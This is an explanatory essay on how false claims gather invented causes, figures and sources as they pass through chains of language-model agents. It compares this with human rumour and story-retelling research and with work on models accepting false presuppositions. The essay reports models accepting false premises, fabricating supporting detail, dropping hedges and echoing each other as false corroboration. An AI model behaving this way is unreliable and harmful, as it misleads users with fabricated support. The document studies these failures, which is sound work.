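# How false premises gather fabricated supporting detail as they pass through chains of language models

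## What can happen to a false claim in a chain of language models

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and continues it, one small piece at a time. People first used these models mostly by typing a question and reading the answer, but increasingly one model's output goes to another model. For example, a research tool may have one model search for documents, a second summarise them and a third turn the summaries into a report, and the person who asked sees only the report. A chain is a sequence of language-model calls in which each call after the first receives text from an earlier call. A handoff is the point at which one call's output becomes another call's input. The calls in a chain can all be to the same model. Researchers usually call the participants agents, meaning model calls that have a task and sometimes tools such as a search engine.

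If an early text in the chain contains a false statement, a later model may correct it, leave it out or repeat it. The model may also add causes, figures and sources that were not in its input. The last text in the chain can then look better supported than the first, even though nobody has checked anything in between.

### Rewriting, pipelines and debates

The simplest chain is repeated rewriting. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, took a 195-word news article about a library renovation and passed it through 100 successive calls to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Every call received the same instruction, to share the important parts with the next AI agent, and none had any memory of earlier steps. The current text is therefore the chain's only memory. If the name of a source drops out at step three, step four can't restore it except by guessing. *LLM as a Broken Telephone*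 (2025) applies the same design mainly to translation, and takes its title from the children's game in which players pass a message down a line and laugh at what comes out. (People who retell stories also lose and add material in fairly regular ways.)

In a pipeline, each model has a different job. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a pipeline for financial analysis. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst computes changes and ratios, a Writer turns the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a Reviewer checks the prose. Each later agent receives only the previous agent's text, so the Reviewer can detect figures that contradict each other but can't check them against the filings.

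Some pipelines give later models more context. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) gave each agent the original prompt and everything earlier agents had written. A later model therefore has more to check against, but its input also repeats any early error several times.

In a debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again. This makes a debate a chain with loops, since one agent's claim goes to its peers and may come back to that agent in a peer's words. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) ran debates of three agents for up to five turns. They took the group's answer either from an anonymous vote or, under what they call consensus, from the last speaker's answer in the final turn.

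Real systems mix these forms. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with defined inputs and outputs. As a side effect, an agent probably receives another model's guess in much the same form as the result of a database query.

### Where the false premise comes from

A false premise is a false statement that a model receives as given. A user may supply it by mistake. Becker and colleagues list several other ways it can enter: documents fetched by a retrieval system, web search, a noisy or manipulated source, an agent's misreading of a reliable one, and the model's own hallucination, meaning output that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. These origins are hard to tell apart after one handoff. If a chain passes on only text, a figure the first model made up looks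 the same to the second as one copied from an annual report.

Experimenters usually plant a known falsehood, called an injected error, and track it through the chain rather than wait for a model to hallucinate. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures across 140 questions immediately after the Researcher had finished, changing dollar amounts by 15 to 40 percent. This method gives an exact record of what happened to each error, but it loses some realism because a random change to a number may not resemble the mistakes that models make unprompted.

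A false claim is also different from an unsupported one, and much of the evidence concerns only unsupported claims. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes factuality errors, which contradict the facts a task takes as its reference, from faithfulness errors, which contradict the material the agent was given or lack support in it. A model that accurately copies a false document makes a factuality error but not a faithfulness error. The reverse happens when a model adds a correct date from memory but attributes it to a document that doesn't contain it.

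In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) sent claims from a fact-checking dataset through five-stage chains. They chose claims that the available evidence neither supported nor refuted, so some are presumably true. Their results are therefore evidence about how models invent support, but only indirect evidence about how false claims acquire it.

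### Six outcomes, with an invented example

The first text in this example chain is about a made-up island ferry: "The Eastmere ferry carried 32,000 passengers in 2022. One local newsletter suggests that it may have carried 40,000 in 2023." The 2022 figure is right. The ferry's accounts show 24,000 passengers for 2023, so the newsletter's figure is wrong. The next model might write any of the following.

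| Outcome | The next text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | "The ferry carried 24,000 passengers in 2023." | The truth replaces the false claim |
| Deletion | "The ferry carried 32,000 passengers in 2022." | The false claim disappears and nothing replaces it |
| Persistence | "A newsletter suggests the ferry may have carried 40,000 passengers in 2023." | Nothing of substance |
| Hedge loss | "The ferry carried 40,000 passengers in 2023." | "May" and "one newsletter suggests" are gone |
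| Elaboration by derivation | "Passenger numbers rose by 25 percent in 2023." | A calculation from the false figure |
| Elaboration by invention | "A spring fare cut lifted traffic to 40,000, harbour authority figures show." | A new cause and a new source, both made up |
| False corroboration | "The council briefing and the tourist board both give 40,000." | Two models wrote those documents from the same newsletter |

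To correct a false claim, a model needs the right information from the accounts, a search tool, or its training. It can delete the claim without that information, but later stages then get no warning that the claim was false. If one of them finds the newsletter again, it can reintroduce the 40,000 figure.

Persistence is harder to spot than the table suggests. Xie and colleagues count an agent as having adopted a falsehood if its output logically entails the claim or if the output's conclusion would not hold without it. The sentence "The operator should order a second boat" may depend entirely on the passenger figure of 40,000, but a search for that number would miss it.

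Hedge loss is easy to overlook because it adds no new fact. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example from radiology in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. A report listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation of an empty space behind the breastbone, and a model's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease outright. The finding and the diagnosis are the same in both versions, but a doctor who reads the paraphrase has less reason to look for other explanations. When rewriting a text, most of the models they tested were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise its certainty as to lower it.

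These outcomes can occur together. For example, the sentence about the fare cut omits the hedge and any mention of the newsletter, adds a cause, and attributes the number to an organization that never published it.

Published studies classify changes to a claim differently, which affects what each study can detect. After a separate test for contradiction, Cao and Dou use a model to judge whether the original claim entails each later output and whether the output entails the original. If each entails the other, the output is equivalent. If only the output entails the original, it is expanded, meaning that it keeps the old claim and adds something. If only the original entails the output, it is contracted, and if neither entails the other, the claim has drifted or been lost. The expanded category is close to elaboration, but strictly it also includes hedge loss, since "the ferry carried 40,000"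 entails "the ferry may have carried 40,000" and the reverse is not true. The scheme has no category for false corroboration, because that concerns the relation between several texts and their common origin.

In one of the more detailed accounts of how claims change at handoffs, Jamshidi and colleagues follow individual claims from one agent to the next and sort them as corrected, preserved, weakened, amplified, deleted, transformed or overcorrected. Overcorrection, a useful category, means that an agent distorts or needlessly removes something true. But the scheme has no category for elaboration, because the procedure starts from the claims in the earlier text and looks for the nearest match in the later one. The invented fare cut has no earlier counterpart, so it isn't classified. "Amplified" doesn't cover it either, because it means that a claim's match scores worse for hallucination than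 the claim itself did.

### Consequences of an error and inventions around it

Singh and Pawar illustrate both kinds of elaboration in one example. An error puts Boeing's cost of goods sold at 71.2 billion dollars instead of the correct 63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the false figure to compute a year-on-year rise of 8.3 percent. The Writer then writes that costs rose by 8.3 percent, "reflecting supply chain disruptions".

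The percentage is a calculation that a careful human analyst would also have made from the same numbers. The Writer added the supply chain disruptions, which were not in the figures, because disruptions of that kind can explain rising costs.

A conclusion that follows from a premise is not evidence for that premise, even if it looks like a second fact. If the premise is false, the conclusion can also be badly wrong. The Eastmere ferry's traffic fell by a quarter in 2023, but correct arithmetic on the newsletter's figure of 40,000 gave a rise of a quarter. The error is still traceable, because anyone can redo the sum with the correct figure of 24,000.

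The fare cut is worse in this respect because it remains in the text after the passenger figure is corrected. A later model might well write that traffic fell *despite* the fare cut. Someone has to check the fare cut separately, and it could even turn out to be true by chance.

Some cases fall near the boundary between reasoning from a premise and inventing support for it. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave models arithmetic problems with an extra premise in the question. One premise was that Jones sells some items for three dollars each, a price that wasn't in the problem. The model multiplied by 14 and answered 42 dollars. As Madiraju grants, this is legitimate conditional reasoning, because the person asking stipulated the price. On reading-comprehension items, however, models sometimes began by stating that the premise was in the passage. This is invention,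 because it is a false claim about the passage and cites it as the source of the asker's assumption.

Some added details are figures derived from the false premise, while others are invented causes or sources. A study that counts them all as hallucinations doesn't separate the two kinds, though they need different remedies. The figures need to be recalculated from a correct premise, and the causes and sources need to be checked against the facts or the document they cite.

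### When two confirmations are really one

False corroboration is apparent confirmation of a claim by sources or models that all depend on the same origin. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) retells the standard illustration, from Wittgenstein, of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. Two different papers relying on one wire-service report would give him slightly more evidence, since two newsrooms handled the material, but less than two separate investigations would.

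In simple cases, the discount for correlated reports can be calculated exactly. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a result for reports whose errors are normally distributed with the same variance and a correlation ρ between any two. In that case, k reports are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Three reports are worth three if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.5 at a correlation of 0.5, and only one at full correlation, as with extra copies of the same newspaper. Adding more reports helps little at a correlation of 0.5, where even a hundred are worth just under two.

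Agents in a chain may not be independent, because they may have read the same document or the same intermediate text. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a shared model family or upstream tool can also make three agents' messages worth much less than three independent ones. In an example from Anthropic, 30 agents running on the same model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. If copies of a model choose the same arbitrary name, their agreement on a passenger figure should carry little weight.

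A reader needs some idea of the provenance of dependent reports to discount them, meaning a record of where a claim came from and what each stage did to it. *LaunderBench* (2026) tests how well models use such records. It distinguishes direct observation by a witness, testimony by the person the witness told, and hearsay, which is everything further along. Some of its test cases are sets of search results with "fake corroboration" in their pattern of citations.

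### The argument that chains fabricate support

These pieces combine into an argument with five premises.

1. A model often accepts a false premise that it receives.
2. The model adds detail that supports the premise.
3. Rewriting strips the signs that would expose the claim, such as hedges and attributions.
4. The next model treats the result as established.
5. Models and readers count endorsements from a common origin as independent.

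Therefore the final text looks better supported than the first, while the evidence for the claim has stayed exactly where it was.

Madiraju tested how readily models accept premises by comparing unsupported statements they could calculate with (a price) to equally unsupported ones they couldn't (a birthplace). Models pointed out that the question was unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often when they could calculate with the statement. The four models were small by current standards, and nobody had told them to reject such premises, so the result shows their default behavior more than an inability.

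A false claim can lose its warning signs as models relay it. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that names and places tended to survive relaying, while hedges, quotations and attributions were lost. The next model may then accept the claim without challenge. Becker and colleagues describe a digital forensics test by Trivedi in which an examiner's interpretation of file timestamps rested on an unsupported premise about the default settings of Windows 10. The models had the knowledge needed to identify the problem, but most of them confirmed the interpretation.

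Even if each of the five steps happens often, the full sequence may be rare. If each step happened in 70 percent of cases, independently of the others, all five would happen in about 17 percent. But the steps probably aren't independent, since a claim plausible enough for a model to accept is also easy for it to embellish. A long chain also gives each step many chances to happen, though later models correct or drop many errors. Multiplying guesses can't settle how common the full sequence is, so someone has to measure it.

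The second and third premises are also in tension. A model that strips quotations, percentages and attributions from a text should strip the invented ones too. In the library article, an average of fewer than 9 of 26 tracked details remained after 100 steps, which does not suggest that support accumulates. Yet human readers rated the relayed texts as more credible and more polished than the originals. The conclusion could therefore hold in a weaker form, in which a false claim gains no new support but looks better because the doubts around it have been removed.

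What happens to a false claim likely depends on the task. An instruction to pass on the important parts encourages a model to cut. A Writer that must produce 300 words from a handful of figures has to add material, which it may invent.

The fifth premise applies mainly to chains that branch, as in a debate or a search that returns several pages. These chains may end in false consensus, where most models in a group have adopted the same false claim. A chain without branches, where each model rewrites the previous model's output, can reach the conclusion without the fifth premise.

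### Why a falling error rate can hide more falsehoods

Suppose the text at stage one of a chain contains 10 claims, 4 of them false, and the text at stage two contains 20 claims, 6 of them false. A paper might reasonably report this as an improvement because the error rate has dropped from 40 to 30 percent, even though the number of false claims has risen by half.

The count rises whenever the text grows by a larger factor than the rate falls. Here the text doubled while the rate fell by a factor of 1.33.

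The best-known good news about chains is attenuation, a fall in measured error from the start of a chain to its end. Jamshidi and colleagues score each response by averaging a hallucination score over its claims. In chains of three agents, the average fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. But if the last response made about 55 percent more claims than the first, the total of the scores would have stayed the same, and with more claims than that it would have risen. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether the total fell. Factual accuracy, which they measured separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the same chains.

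Even without a chain, a model's output can become less accurate as it gets longer. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that the share of correct facts in model-written biographies fell from about 94.5 percent at 100 words to 90.5 percent at around 500. If the number of facts is proportional to the number of words, the longer biography contains between eight and nine times as many errors as the shorter one.

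Cao and Dou measure "unsupported detail accretion", the fraction of an output's factual units that neither the original claim nor any available evidence supports. In chains that used one model throughout, this fraction rose from 0.207 after the first stage to 0.311 after the fifth. In chains where five different models took turns, it rose from 0.060 to 0.590.

These are among the few direct measurements of elaboration, and their direction fits the argument. But the measure is a fraction, so it doesn't show how many details the models added. It also counts corrections as unsupported details. For example, "the ferry carried 24,000" would count as unsupported if the original claim said 40,000. In the mixed chain, the share of outputs that contradicted the original claim rose from about 2 to 21 percent, so some of the apparent added detail may be disagreement.

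In the ferry example, neither the rate nor the count of errors captures how the false claims support one another. The first text made two claims, one of them false and hedged, so its error rate was 50 percent. Suppose the final text makes ten claims. Six are true remarks about the route and the boats, and four are false: the 40,000 passengers, the 25 percent rise, the fare cut and the harbour authority's figures. The error rate has fallen to 40 percent, but the newsletter's mistake is now supported by an invented trend, cause and official source.

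## What people lose and add when they retell stories and rumours

When people pass a story along a chain in a laboratory, most of its details disappear, but a rumour in a real community can gain detail as people discuss it. Psychologists and sociologists have studied both patterns for decades. The conditions under which each occurs give some idea of when a chain of language models might invent support for a false claim.

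### "The War of the Ghosts"

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett ran the most famous retelling experiments at Cambridge in the 1910s. In *Remembering* (1932), he argued that many people in succession shape the form a rumour or story finally takes within a group. His method of serial reproduction imitates this process. One person reads a text, waits 15 to 30 minutes and writes it out from memory. The next person reads that version and does the same.

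Bartlett's best-known text was the Native American story "The War of the Ghosts". Two young men go to a river to hunt seals and meet a war party in canoes. One of them joins the party, hears during the battle that he is wounded, feels nothing and concludes that his companions are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone. At sunrise he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies. The story doesn't explain how these events are connected, and Bartlett chose it partly to see what educated English readers would do about that.

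*Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (Wagoner, 2015) reviews how Bartlett's readers changed a story when they retold it. They left things out, especially the names of places. They also replaced unusual wording with conventional wording, so that "canoes" became "boats" and "hunting seals" became "fishing". And they rationalised, Bartlett's term for changing a puzzling item until it makes sense to the reteller. One reader decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, which removed the supernatural from the story.

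In one chain, the "something black" became a "black thing" that rushed from the man's mouth. By the fourth retelling it was his soul, which "fled black from his mouth". Later versions said that his spirit had left the world, and the last said only that he died. Each writer made a modest change, but the soul is an explanation that the original doesn't contain, and later readers had no way to tell that it had been added.

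Bartlett also tested newspaper reports, arguments and drawings. Wagoner notes that stories tended to gain explanatory links, while arguments lost theirs and were reduced to a statement of conventional opinion. If this holds more widely, people retelling the story of the Eastmere ferry's year are likely to add a cause, such as the fare cut, and people retelling the case against the newsletter's figure are likely to drop the reasons.

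Drawings sometimes gained detail as people copied them from memory. One chain began with an Egyptian sign for an owl. Later participants turned the curve of the wing into a tail, added whiskers and a ribbon with a bow, and ended with a black cat. So even one-way copying can add a good deal, at least when the copier thinks they recognise the subject.

Gaps in the original story seem to be part of why retellings change it. In a 1959 replication that Wagoner describes, Paul wrote a version of "The War of the Ghosts" with the missing links filled in, and people remembered it more accurately than the original. Paul also found that some people habitually added material to connect the events, while others stripped the story down. He then built chains with only one type of person in each, and the type predicted how the story changed.

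Bartlett himself gave several examples of remarkably accurate recall, as Ost and Costall point out in *Misremembering Bartlett*, so these results don't show that memory always distorts. On his theory, people transform material that fits their existing knowledge badly and keep material that fits it well. A later test supports this. After five retellings, people had preserved a well-worn urban myth, the Vanishing Hitchhiker, better than "The War of the Ghosts". A false claim that is familiar should therefore survive retelling better than a true one that isn't.

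Bartlett also thought that his experiments encouraged people to shorten stories, and that writing a story out is very different from telling it to listeners. His participants wrote without an audience to ask them what happened next.

### Levelling, sharpening and assimilation

Gordon Allport and Leo Postman brought the method closer to rumour in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947). One person studied a picture and described it aloud from memory to a second person who hadn't seen it. The second told a third, and so on. About 70 percent of the details disappeared in the first five or six tellings, which would be roughly a fifth of the remaining details per telling if the rate of loss were constant.

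Allport and Postman sorted the changes into three processes. In levelling, tellers drop details, which makes the account shorter and easier to tell. In sharpening, they emphasise the few details they keep, sometimes exaggerating them. For example, one man in a picture often became "four" or "several" men. In assimilation, they reshape the account to fit what they expect, believe or care about.

Allport and Postman's best-known example of assimilation comes from a picture of a subway car in which a white man holding a razor argues with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments with this picture, the final report put the razor in the Black man's hand (reprinted in Schramm, *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, 1954). They didn't think this proved that the tellers felt hatred, because a stereotype picked up without strong feeling could produce the same switch. The tellers'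 interests could also shape an account. When a group of police officers retold the story of a picture that included a policeman, the whole story came to centre on him, and his nightstick became the main object of the dispute.

The razor switch shows that counting surviving details can be misleading. The razor was still in the report, so it would count as a success, even though the report had become false and more damaging.

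Allport and Postman tested only one way in which rumours travel, but they concluded that a rumour is "never under any circumstances a valid guide for belief or conduct". Researchers who followed rumours in the field found other patterns.

### Rumours that grow

The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani reviewed this dispute in an encyclopedia article, *Rumor*. One of his main examples is a 1951 study by Peterson and Gist of the public excitement after the murder of a 15-year-old girl. Suspicion settled on a man who had employed her as a babysitter. People then added reports about his absence from a party at the time of the crime, his relationship with his wife, and other facts that the police were supposedly suppressing. These additions suggested an opportunity and a hint of a motive, and offered a reason why no official had confirmed any of it. This kind of growth in a rumour is often called snowballing.

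Shibutani's second case is a rumour in a housing project that a community worker trying to set up a nursery school was a communist. Festinger and his associates found in 1948 that 62 percent of residents with children aged one to five had heard it, compared with 28 percent of other residents. Here too, details emerged that seemed to support the claim.

Both are close human parallels to elaboration, but neither gives a rate. The researchers arrived after the rumour had started, so they had no fixed original text to compare with later versions. They also couldn't always tell an invented detail from a true one that had leaked out. A rumour can be true, and in *Rumors Have Rules*, Spiro and Starbird (2023) value the word partly because, unlike "misinformation", it leaves open whether a report is true. True reports gather details too, so added detail alone doesn't show that people are making things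 up.

In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) avoided part of this problem by planting a rumour themselves. A school principal abruptly removed four girls from their classes, and the researchers had spread the rumour that this was connected to some missing examination papers. They reported no sign that the planted rumour became distorted. However, girls for whom the issue was important passed the rumour on and speculated far more, and their speculation involved new rumours.

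The girls repeated the planted sentence correctly, but other claims appeared alongside it. A researcher who checked only the planted sentence would have found no errors, so the result is easy to misread as evidence of accuracy.

Rumours can also become more accurate as they spread. Shibutani reports that Caplow found this with many rumours among American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War. The soldiers had good reason to care whether a report was true. They checked what they could, dropped details that officials denied, and stopped relying on men whose earlier reports had proved wrong.

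### Why discussion adds what retelling loses

A rumour can therefore shrink, grow or become more accurate, and there are several theories of when each happens. Allport and Postman proposed that the amount of rumour in circulation varies with the importance of the subject multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence. Because the two are multiplied, no rumour arises if either is zero. According to Shibutani, nobody has demonstrated the exact relationship, though these do seem to be the variables that matter.

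The formula covers how much rumour there is but not whether it becomes more or less accurate. In 1965, H. Taylor Buckner linked accuracy to the attitude, or "set", of the people involved. *Dispersed Collectivities* (Flynn, 2021) lists the three sets in Buckner's theory. People with a critical set have the knowledge and motive to test a report, so they tend to remove errors. People with an uncritical set can't test it or don't want to, and they tend to add whatever seems to fit. People with a transmission set have no stake in the content and just pass it on, like most participants in a laboratory chain. Buckner expected repeated discussion within a group to speed up whichever tendency was present.

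Shibutani saw rumour as a kind of group problem-solving. People who lack official news pool what they know and settle on the account that seems most plausible. They challenge details that don't fit and add others that make the account more convincing. This makes the story more coherent, but coherence is a poor guide to truth when people have chosen the details because they fit.

In a laboratory chain, each person hears one version, has to rely on memory and cannot ask anyone else, so a detail that one person forgets is lost to everyone after them. In a town, people hear the same story from several neighbours, so a forgotten detail can come back. People also ask questions that nobody present can answer, such as why the man left the party. Someone guesses, and the next person may repeat the guess as something they heard.

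The two kinds of study also count different things. A laboratory researcher counts the details in the last person's version, whereas a field researcher collects everything in circulation. If ten neighbours each repeat an accusation with two details of their own, twenty details may circulate in the town even though nobody tells more than two. The same rumour can therefore undergo both levelling and snowballing. Shibutani makes much the same point, that each item may become more concise while additional reports accumulate around it.

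Comparing field and laboratory results doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these differences. The school experiment comes closest, since it compared important with less important issues. It found more speculation about the important ones. A later experiment suggests that conversation alone is probably not enough to make a story grow.

### Risk messages in chains of ten people

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) describes an experiment with 15 chains of up to ten people, who could talk freely. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, then discussed it with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The researchers recorded the conversations and tracked 61 units of information, such as a particular side effect in mice.

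In one chain presented as typical, the first speaker mentioned 30 units. The second passed on 13 of these, and only 3 reached the end, all distorted. Participants also introduced 7 new units along the way, and 2 of these were among the 5 units in the final conversation.

A new unit could be true, and it didn't have to support anything. It could be a personal anecdote, which was one of the researchers' categories. But the example shows why loss and invention have to be counted separately. After the first two positions, each unit had about a 20 percent chance of disappearing at each step, while the chance of a new one appearing stayed roughly constant along the chain.

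Different chains also ended up with different stories. At the first position, an average of 53 percent of the units in one chain's message were missing from another's. By the tenth position, 87 percent were. By then, one chain was focused on Greenpeace protests, another on breast-feeding and a third on environmental damage.

The attitude towards triclosan lasted better. The researchers labelled each sentence as positive, negative or neutral about triclosan. According to their fitted curves, the number of negative sentences at the tenth position was about 24 percent of the number at the first, compared with only 11 percent for positive sentences. People who considered triclosan riskier tended to pass on a more negative message, though the correlation was modest (0.25). On average, listeners' views moved about 45 percent of the way towards the balance of negative and positive statements in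 the message they heard.

This is a human parallel to hedge loss. People at the end of a chain can hold a firm opinion that they got from others after nearly all of the evidence behind it has dropped out, so they can't check the reasons for it. One weakness of the study is that almost none of the participants had heard of triclosan, so the researchers had to estimate their earlier views from their general attitudes to chemicals in food and cosmetics.

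### Drift towards what people already expect

If each person shifts a message slightly towards their own view, the message at the end of a long chain may reflect the people more than the original. Griffiths, Kalish and Lewandowsky set out a precise version of this idea in a 2008 review of theory and experiments on cultural evolution. It comes from research on iterated learning, in which each person learns from what the previous learner produced.

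In a simple example, each person in a chain thinks, before reading anything, that the ferry's passenger numbers probably rose in 2023, with a likelihood of 80 percent. Each also knows that one text in ten gets the direction of change wrong. The original text correctly reports that numbers fell.

For the first reader, either numbers rose and the text is wrong (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08), or numbers fell and the text is right (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18). The probability that they rose is therefore 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31 percent. This is sensible, since the reader has taken the text seriously and lowered a strong expectation from 80 percent.

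If each reader chooses "rose" or "fell" with the probabilities they have worked out, then writes a text that gets the direction wrong one time in ten, the share of chains in which the reader concludes that numbers rose is 31 percent at the first reader, 54 percent at the second, 66 percent at the third and 80 percent at the tenth. If the original text had said that numbers rose, the share would have started at 97 percent and also reached 80 percent by the tenth reader. By then the original makes no noticeable difference, and the share matches the expectation that everyone began with, although each reader reasoned correctly about the text they received.

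Readers who pass a story along a chain go wrong together because each counts the same expectation as new information. The text that reaches the fifth reader already contains the first four readers' expectations, but the fifth treats it as an ordinary report and applies the expectation again. This double counting can happen even when everyone is careful and honest.

The result depends on how readers choose and what they initially expect. If they always pick the more probable conclusion instead of choosing in proportion to the odds, the same chain drifts towards an even split between "rose" and "fell". If these readers initially give "rose" a 95 percent chance instead of 80, they conclude that numbers rose regardless of the text. The calculation therefore shows that small, reasonable adjustments can erase the original message, but not that every chain ends at its members' expectations.

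Moussaïd and colleagues also used computer simulations to study how messages change along chains of people. In their model, each listener's view moved part of the way towards the message, and each speaker then altered the message at random with a tilt towards their own view. In chains of like-minded people, a neutral message drifted to match the group, and mild leanings often became extreme. Even a neutral message in a neutral group could become strongly slanted after enough random changes. The results depend on the rules the researchers chose, but with ten steps and a realistic mix of opinions, they resembled those of the experiment.

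Experiments on stereotypes also fit the idea of drift. Wagoner describes a study in which Kashima (2000) passed a story about a man and a woman along chains of five people. Early participants tended to reproduce details that went against gender stereotypes, perhaps because such details are striking. Towards the end of the chain, details that matched the stereotypes survived better, so a test of a single retelling would have wrongly suggested that retelling favours details that break stereotypes.

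### How far the comparison with models holds

A language model has the previous text in its input while it writes, so it could copy every word rather than recall it after a quarter of an hour, as Bartlett's participants did. The kind of forgetting Bartlett described therefore can't explain what models leave out, including hedges.

The model lost details more slowly than people did. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's library article, about two thirds of the tracked details were gone after 100 calls to a model, while Allport and Postman's participants lost a similar share in five or six tellings. The two studies used different materials and defined a detail differently, but the gap is large.

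People can distort a source even when they have access to it. Scholars, for example, can misrepresent papers they cite and could reread. When people passed information about risks such as nuclear power and food additives along a chain, showing them the original information again did not reduce the bias that had built up. Readers who already have an interpretation may well use the source to confirm it.

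What people are asked to do affects how they retell a story, as it does for models. In 1967, Gauld and Stephenson told participants to write down only what they were sure they remembered, and counted few errors. Wagoner objects that they counted only extreme departures from the story and had participants recall it immediately. When Bergman and Roediger compared strict and loose instructions in 1999, the instructions seemed to affect the first reproduction but made no difference a week later. A model has no such delay between reading and writing, so strict instructions could have a more lasting effect on it if every call in the chain includes them.

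The comparison with human retelling seems strongest for expectations. A model's training gives it expectations about what usually causes what, and a chain that calls one model repeatedly resembles a chain of extremely like-minded people. In the calculation above, readers with different expectations would at least have changed the text in different ways. Testing whether real models drift as the calculation predicts would require running transmission chains with the models themselves.

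A stage in a pipeline is also close to what Buckner calls a transmission set, because it normally has to produce an output whether or not the input is worth passing on. People who hear a doubtful rumour can wait for official news or keep quiet. Caplow's soldiers could also stop listening to a man who had misled them before, but a model in a fixed pipeline keeps receiving text from the same source.

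## Why a single model adds detail to a false premise

Every invented detail in a chain comes from a single call to a model. Suppose someone asks a model, "Why did the Eastmere ferry's traffic rise to 40,000 passengers in 2023?" A good answer would correct the premise, since traffic actually fell to 24,000. A model that accepts the figure might still reply that it can't explain the rise. Or it might invent a reason, such as a spring fare cut, which is elaboration.

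Accepting a false premise and adding detail to it are separate steps, though most experiments count them together. Researchers have traced both to how models generate text, the conventions of conversation, the rewards used in training, and a tendency to stay consistent with the text so far. These mechanisms mostly have the same effect, so their contributions are hard to separate.

### Writing one word at a time

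At each step of writing an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next piece of a word), given the question and all the words so far. Software picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

P(answer | question) = P(word 1 | question) × P(word 2 | question, word 1) × …

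The ferry question already contains a rise, a year and a number. In the texts that models learn from, questions like "Why did it rise?" usually come with answers that name a cause, so the model is likely to begin with "Traffic rose because". Almost every natural continuation of that opening is a cause, and a fare cut is a likely one because fare cuts often accompany rising traffic elsewhere. The model can therefore give this answer without looking up anything about the ferry.

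Suppose the model begins 80 percent of its answers with "Traffic rose because" and names a specific cause in 95 percent of those. Then 76 percent of its answers contain an invented cause, and whether an answer contains one depends mostly on its first few words.

Models produce all their text this way, including corrections, so the mechanism can't explain why one model embellishes a premise and another corrects it. Further training can make a correction such as "Traffic actually fell" the more likely opening. The mechanism does suggest that an invented explanation should read as smoothly as a true one, and there is some evidence for that.

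*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested models on real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions in the collection rest on a false presupposition. On a balanced sample of 1,000, the models answered the false-premise questions as fluently as the sound ones. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound did little to separate the two kinds of question. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, four models scored between 0.64 and 0.67, and a fifth scored 0.43 because it approved nearly every question. Readings of the models' internal activity separated the questions better than any of their answers did, so the models seem to contain some information about the false premise that doesn't affect what they write.

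### What a question takes for granted

The ferry question presupposes that traffic rose. It takes the rise for granted, rather than asserting it, and asks about something else. Linguists recognise a presupposition by checking that it survives negation. For example, "The operator regretted that traffic rose" and "The operator didn't regret that traffic rose" both imply that traffic rose.

In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis described a process called accommodation. If a speaker says something that requires a presupposition nobody has yet accepted, listeners normally add it to the shared background, within limits, and continue the conversation as if it had been there all along. This saves time, because people can mention that their dog is ill without first establishing that they own one.

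Whether people accept a presupposition depends partly on how plausible it is. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, point out that people accept "I have to take my dog to the vet" more readily than the same sentence about a penguin. They then tested three models on presuppositions they expected people to reject outright. Each of their 1,104 German prompts presupposed that a well-known politician had been active at another party's conference, sometimes giving a speech and sometimes doing something odder, such as performing a magic show.

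OpenAI's GPT-4o went along with the false presupposition in about 10 percent of its answers, Llama-3-8B in 50 percent and Mistral-7B in 92 percent. One prompt asked whether the right-wing AfD resented that its own co-chair, Tino Chrupalla, had held a language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU. Llama answered that it did, and added that some members had criticised the course as cooperation with a party they reject or even boycott. The prompt hadn't asked how members reacted, but the reaction Llama added fits the AfD's politics quite well, which makes the language course sound more like a real event.

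These models are old and mostly small, and a high rate of accommodation doesn't prove that models follow conversational rules the way people do. Better evidence comes from changing the wording while keeping the claim the same. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into queries at five levels of presupposition. The first level is neutral, the second expresses a tentative belief in the claim, the third treats it as established, the fourth asks for an article supporting it, and the fifth demands an evidence-based article with citations.

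The models agreed with false claims more often as the wording got stronger. Even when they wrote out intermediate reasoning steps before answering, they failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of false claims across all levels of wording strength, and 37 to 70 percent at the strongest level. The claims were the same at each level, so gaps in the models' knowledge can't explain the increase.

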